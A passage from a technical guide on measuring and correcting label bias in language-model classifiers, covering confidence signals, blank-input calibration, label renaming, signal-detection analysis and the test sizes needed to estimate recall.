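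A model's sampling temperature controls how often it gives less probable answers. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran 168,000 trials with three models and found that changing the temperature altered both how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones and how readily the models reported high confidence. Counts taken at different temperatures are therefore not comparable.

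The third option is to ask the model to state its confidence in every label as a percentage. If it only gives 45% for A, its confidence in C could be anywhere from 0% to 55%.

Stated confidence and output probabilities often disagree. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 models on eight classification tasks. The correlation was 0.48 when confidence was averaged for each combination of task, model and prompt, but the correlation across individual items averaged only 0.135. In instruction-tuned models, both kinds of confidence often bunched near the top of the scale, which left little variation to compare. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant remarks to the prompt raised the stated confidence but weakened its link to the output probabilities.

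Which confidence measure is better depends on its use. In Hu's tests, stated confidence was better calibrated than output probabilities for all six general-purpose models, but output probabilities were better than either stated confidence or agreement between repeated samples at ranking answers by how likely they were to be wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) also reports good results for stated confidence. On 100 trivia questions, a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 95% of the time, compared with 77% to 79% for agreement among samples. The extra samples all agreed with six of the 17 wrong answers from two models.

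Results with recent models on a harder task are much worse. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging an author's age from their writing. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence correlated only 0.12 with whether it was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and an older GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4's confidence stayed so close to 88 out of 100 that it gave almost no information about individual answers.

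One explanation is that stated confidence reflects a model's commitment to its answer more than the answer's correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

Training a model to predict its own accuracy helps, but may fail on exactly the items that matter here. Yax and colleagues trained ten models to do this and compared the results with output consistency, a measure of how concentrated the answer probabilities are:

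consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. The trained confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but followed consistency on other topics. For example, when one Qwen model trained on medical questions was tested on new medical topics, its confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was far too confident on questions where it consistently chose the same wrong answer.

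Excluding a category produces this kind of error. For the typical C item above, consistency is 0.08 for the near-miss model and 0.90 for the excluding model. A confidence measure that follows consistency would therefore be highest for the model that neglects C most.

### Two test mixes

A tester should use a natural mix of test items, which matches the population where the classifier will work, to see whether a preference for one category helps accuracy in practice. The tester should also use a balanced mix, with equal numbers from each category, to include enough items from rare categories.

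The proportion of harmful texts in a test can change which model ranks higher. In Hu's balanced test, Gemma 2 9B was right on 83% of texts and OLMo 2 7B on 68%, because OLMo missed 54% of the harmful ones. If only 5% of texts were harmful and each model's error rates on harmful and harmless texts stayed the same, Gemma would be right on 74% and OLMo on 88%.

When a model labels items one at a time, its recall for each category should be the same in both mixes, apart from chance. A larger difference suggests that the items within a category differ between the samples, perhaps because the tester collected the rare ones in another way. The worst case would be choosing C items from those the model has already labelled C, since this guarantees a high recall.

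### Measuring the prior with blank items

A blank item, called a content-free input, can show which label a prior favours and how strongly. In an example from *Calibrate Before Use*, which introduced the method, the prompt contained a negative film review and a positive one, followed by "N/A" as the item to classify. GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. An even prior would give 50%, so the tilt is ln(0.618 / 0.382), or about 0.48 in log-odds.

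To remove the prior, the tester divides each label's probability by its probability on the blank item, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For a review that scored 60% positive, the division gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "negative". After rescaling, the review is 48% positive, so its label changes to "negative". The blank-item probabilities apply only to the exact prompt used to measure them.

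No blank input is completely neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both, the two texts match, and the model leans towards saying that the sentence answers the question. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Next Token*, compared corrections based on "N/A", an empty string and a marker for unknown words. A 13-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven datasets was 56.5% without correction, 58.5% with "N/A", 62.2% with the empty string and 60.8% with the unknown-word marker. On a task with emotion labels, "N/A" lowered accuracy from 36.8% to 27.5%, while the empty string raised it to 41.1%.

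*Calibrate Before Use* averages the results for "N/A", an empty string and a mask marker to rely less on any one blank. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* instead joins random words from the task's own unlabelled texts into an item of average length, repeats this many times and averages the probabilities. If the favoured labels differ from blank to blank, the results aren't a usable measure of the prior.

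### Moving and renaming the labels

Changing the order and names of the labels helps show why a model prefers some of them. If C's recall recovers when C moves up the list, its position was part of the problem. If recall recovers when C is renamed with a synonym, the original name was part of the problem. If the model misclassifies the same items under every name and order, the cause is more likely the category's definition or difficulty.

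K rotations of a list of K labels put every label in every position once. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* measures position preference as how often a model chooses a position minus how often that position holds the right answer. Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" in 12 combinations of model and test set. In four of them, the model switched from mostly making one kind of error to mostly making the other. Rewording the instruction caused this switch only once.

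Neutral names such as "Category 1" remove the associations of the original words, but also remove information. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) compared original, inverted and abstract label names for detecting illicit advertising. With fewer than 16 solved examples in the prompt, the model relied heavily on what the names meant. Neutral names therefore need written definitions or plenty of examples, and will probably reduce recall somewhat in every category.

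The tester should also rerun the original prompt unchanged, as in the swap-and-replicate audit by Mozo Quesada and colleagues. In the study of farm images, two runs with the same settings produced identical text for only about half the items, so some answers will change regardless of the label names.

### Removing the right label

The next check adds "none of these" to the list of labels and removes the right label for some items. In the farm-image study, the right answer was missing from 30% of the multiple-choice questions. The researchers recorded how often models correctly answered "None of the above", how often they chose a wrong label instead, and how often they answered "None of the above" when the right label was there. Without the last figure, a model that chooses "none" too often could appear good at detecting missing labels.

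In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), accuracy dropped from about 63% to 28.5% when "None of the Above" replaced the correct answer. A tester can exclude items the model never understood by keeping only those the model solved in every earlier run, as Kim and Jung did.

A classifier's wrong choices are the most useful data for measuring a skew. If it assigns A, B and C items to the same remaining label once their correct label is removed, it probably favours that label. If it assigns each item to the most similar remaining category, the choices give little evidence of a preference.

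The tester should leave "none of these" off the list of options when measuring the prior, because it is the sensible answer to a blank item. Models may also give this option too little probability. The six video models in *When No Answer Is Correct* mostly gave it a probability close to zero, even when it was the right answer.

### Separating preference from difficulty

With two categories, a tester can split a pair of recalls into how well the model distinguishes the categories and how far it leans towards one. The calculation comes from signal detection theory, which Cacioli applies to language models' confidence. Let z(r) be the point on a standard normal curve with a share r of the curve below it. Then

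separation = z(recall on A) + z(recall on B)

tilt towards A = z(recall on A) − z(recall on B)

In the two-category example, the recalls are Φ(1 + b/2) and Φ(1 − b/2), so the separation is 2 whatever the prior, and the tilt is b. Applying the formulas to the error rates in Hu's balanced test gives the following results.

| Model | Recall, harmful | Recall, harmless | Separation | Tilt towards "harmful" |
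|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.5% | 72.8% | 2.05 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.9% | 84.9% | 1.67 | −0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 89.8% | 59.7% | 1.52 | 1.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.9% | 90.2% | 1.19 | −1.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.3% | 15.2% | 0.40 | 2.45 |

Llama has by far the largest tilt, but also the smallest separation, at 0.40. With the same separation and no tilt, its recall would be 58% on both categories, so its accuracy would rise only from 54% to 58%. The tilt therefore explains why its errors are so one-sided, but it explains little of its overall error rate.

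The formulas assume that evidence for both categories follows bell curves of equal width. If harmless texts vary much more than harmful ones, some of that difference will appear as tilt. A tester should therefore check that the tilt agrees with the prior measured on blank items before attributing it to a preference. Hu's figures also combine seven collections with different definitions of harm, which may make the separation look smaller than it is within any one of them.

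With more than two categories, the ranking score is a rough measure of difficulty. If a category has a high ranking score but low recall, the model can distinguish its items from the rest but rarely predicts that category. A low ranking score suggests that the model can't distinguish them.

A better control compares each category with itself across different prompts. The tester runs the same items with, say, ten sets of label names or solved examples, and measures each category's prior and recall each time. The items' difficulty stays roughly constant because the items don't change, so if C's recall rises whenever its prior rises, difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. Comparing different categories under a single prompt is much weaker evidence, since prior and recall can easily correlate by chance across only three or four categories.

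### Shifting the prior

The most informative check is to remove the prior in steps and record recall and accuracy at each step. If the model gave label k a probability of q(k) on the blank items, the tester divides each p(k) by q(k)^a, rescales the results to sum to 1, and takes the label with the highest probability. Setting a to 0 changes nothing, 0.5 removes half the prior in log-odds, and 1 removes all of it.

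The table applies this to the two-category example with a 90:10 mix. One model's prior matches the base rate (b = ln 9), and the other's is too strong (b = 4).

| Prior removed | Recall on A / B, b = ln 9 | Accuracy, b = ln 9 | Recall on A / B, b = 4 | Accuracy, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% / 46.1% | 93.0% | 99.9% / 15.9% | 91.5% |
| Half | 93.9% / 67.4% | 91.3% | 97.7% / 50.0% | 93.0% |
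| All | 84.1% / 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% / 84.1% | 84.1% |

The model with b = ln 9 shows full coupling, because each reduction in its preference helps B and lowers overall accuracy. With b = 4, overall accuracy first rises and then falls as the preference is reduced. A tester who tried only the full correction would conclude that the whole preference was useful, even though half of it reduced accuracy.

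Recall on A falls as recall on B rises in every row, but this alone doesn't show that the prior caused the gap, because raising the weight on B moves labels from A to B in any classifier, including one that is bad at recognising B. The tester therefore has to set the weights from the blank items, without looking at the recalls. If the recalls then become much more even, the measured prior probably caused the gap. Lin and You chose their weights using labelled examples to reduce COBias, so their results show how much a correction can achieve but not how much of the skew a separately measured prior explains.

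Temperature scaling, a common repair for overconfidence, cannot replace this step. It divides all of the model's raw scores by one number T before converting them into probabilities. With T = 3, the excluding model's probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. C's probability is 15 times higher, but A's is still the highest. Dividing every score by the same positive number preserves their order, so the predicted labels and recall stay the same. In log-odds, temperature scaling shrinks the evidence and the prior by the same factor, whereas removing the prior subtracts a constant.

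In Hu's results, the best values of T were between 2.7 and 9.0, and they reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any labels. A developer could therefore report a large improvement in calibration while the classifier still missed the same items.

### What each explanation predicts

The table lists the results to expect if coupling, unequal difficulty or noise explains a low recall. Noise here means chance variation from a small sample or unstable answers.

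| Check | Coupling | Unequal difficulty | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sample of items | Same categories do badly | Same categories do badly | Different categories do badly |
| Blank items | Favour the categories with high recall | No consistent link with recall | Different blanks favour different labels |
| New names or order | Low recall can move to another category | Low recall stays with the same items | Changes are no larger than in an unchanged rerun |
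| Right label removed | Answers move to the favoured labels | Answers move to the most similar label | Answers vary between runs |
| Ranking score of the neglected category | High | Low | Varies between samples |
| Measured prior removed | Recall rises for neglected categories and falls for favoured ones; accuracy on the natural mix falls | Little change | Small changes in no consistent direction |

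In a real classifier, a category may be both difficult and disfavoured, in which case removing the prior would close only part of the gap in recall. If removing the prior evens out the recalls but also raises accuracy on the natural mix, as it did for the news stories, the classifier had a skew without full coupling.

### How many items the test needs

In the 1,000-item example, the model found none of the 50 C items. This result is still compatible with a true recall of about 6%, because a model with 5.8% recall would have about a 5% chance of missing all 50 (0.942⁵⁰). Showing that recall is below 1% would take about 300 C items with no hits.

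Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, compares methods of calculating confidence intervals, the ranges that should contain the true value in 95% of samples. The textbook Wald interval is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the recall measured on n items. With no hits, the interval is 0% to 0%, as if the result were certain. The basic bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test items, gives the same interval because every new sample also contains no hits. In Anglin's simulations with high recalls and fewer than 50 items, Wald intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes only about 60%.

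The Wilson interval is more reliable than the Wald interval. It works as if the sample had about four extra items, half of them hits. For 0 out of 50, it runs from 0% to 7.1%. The upper limit is higher than 5.8% because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For a measured recall of 88% on 30 items, the Wald interval is 76% to almost 100%, and the Wilson interval is 72% to 96%.

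The sample size for recall is the number of items in that category, not the size of the whole test. The table uses Anglin's figures for how many items are needed to get a 95% interval of a given width. The last column shows how many items you would have to choose at random to get that many C items if 5% of items were C.

| True recall | C items for ±10 points | C items for ±5 points | Random items for ±5 points |
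|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 320 | 6,400 |
| 80% | 61 | 245 | 4,900 |
| 90% | 40 | 145 | 2,900 |
| 95% | 31 | 93 | 1,860 |

With three categories, a balanced test needs 735 items, 245 from each, while a random sample needs 4,900.

Test items from the same source provide less information than independent ones. Messages from one customer share a style, so a model that misses one is more likely to miss the others. If ρ is the correlation between results for the same customer and each customer contributes B messages, the effective sample size is n / (1 + ρ(B − 1)). With ρ = 0.1, 150 complaints from five customers, 30 from each, provide about as much information as 38 independent ones. Anglin recommends a further adjustment when there are few customers.

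Two versions of a prompt should be compared on the same items. Suppose renaming the labels corrects the answers to 12 C items and makes 4 others wrong. If the new names made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best. Checking many labels also produces false positives. With 77 topics and a 5% error rate for each check, about four topics would appear neglected by chance. The farm-image study used the Holm method, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

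Measuring calibration for a single category needs the most data, because 50 C items spread over ten bands leave only about five in each. Hu notes that small samples also make calibration error look larger than it is. For a rare category, comparing the average probability the model assigns it with its true share of the test items is more stable than checking each band.

### When the probabilities are hidden

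Some services return only a label. Hu left the calibration results based on output probabilities blank for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini because the service doesn't provide those probabilities. A tester can still calculate recall and predicted-share ratios, change the labels and add a "none of these" option. But calibration for each category, the ranking score and exact shifts of the prior require a probability for every label.

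When a service doesn't report probabilities, repeated sampling can partly replace them. With a hundred answers to a blank item, a tester can estimate a prior of 62% to within about 10 points, which is enough to detect a strong preference but not a slight one. This doesn't work if the service always returns the same answer to the same prompt.

If a C item gets the answer A, the favoured label, the tester can also delete A from the list and ask again. The near-miss model above should then choose C, because it gave C a much higher probability than B. The excluding model gave B and C the same tiny probability, so it could choose either. This test shows only the order of the labels, and it assumes that deleting one doesn't change the order of the others. The decoy effect that Itzhak and colleagues found in GPT-4 is a reason to doubt that assumption.

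Even when a model's probabilities are available, a single reading can mislead if the model reasons before it answers. Once the reasoning has concluded "so this is A", the probability of A may be close to 100%, although another run might have concluded C. The reading therefore measures how firmly the answer follows from that piece of reasoning. To estimate the probability of C for the item itself, the tester has to let the model reason many times from the start and average the probability of C across the runs.
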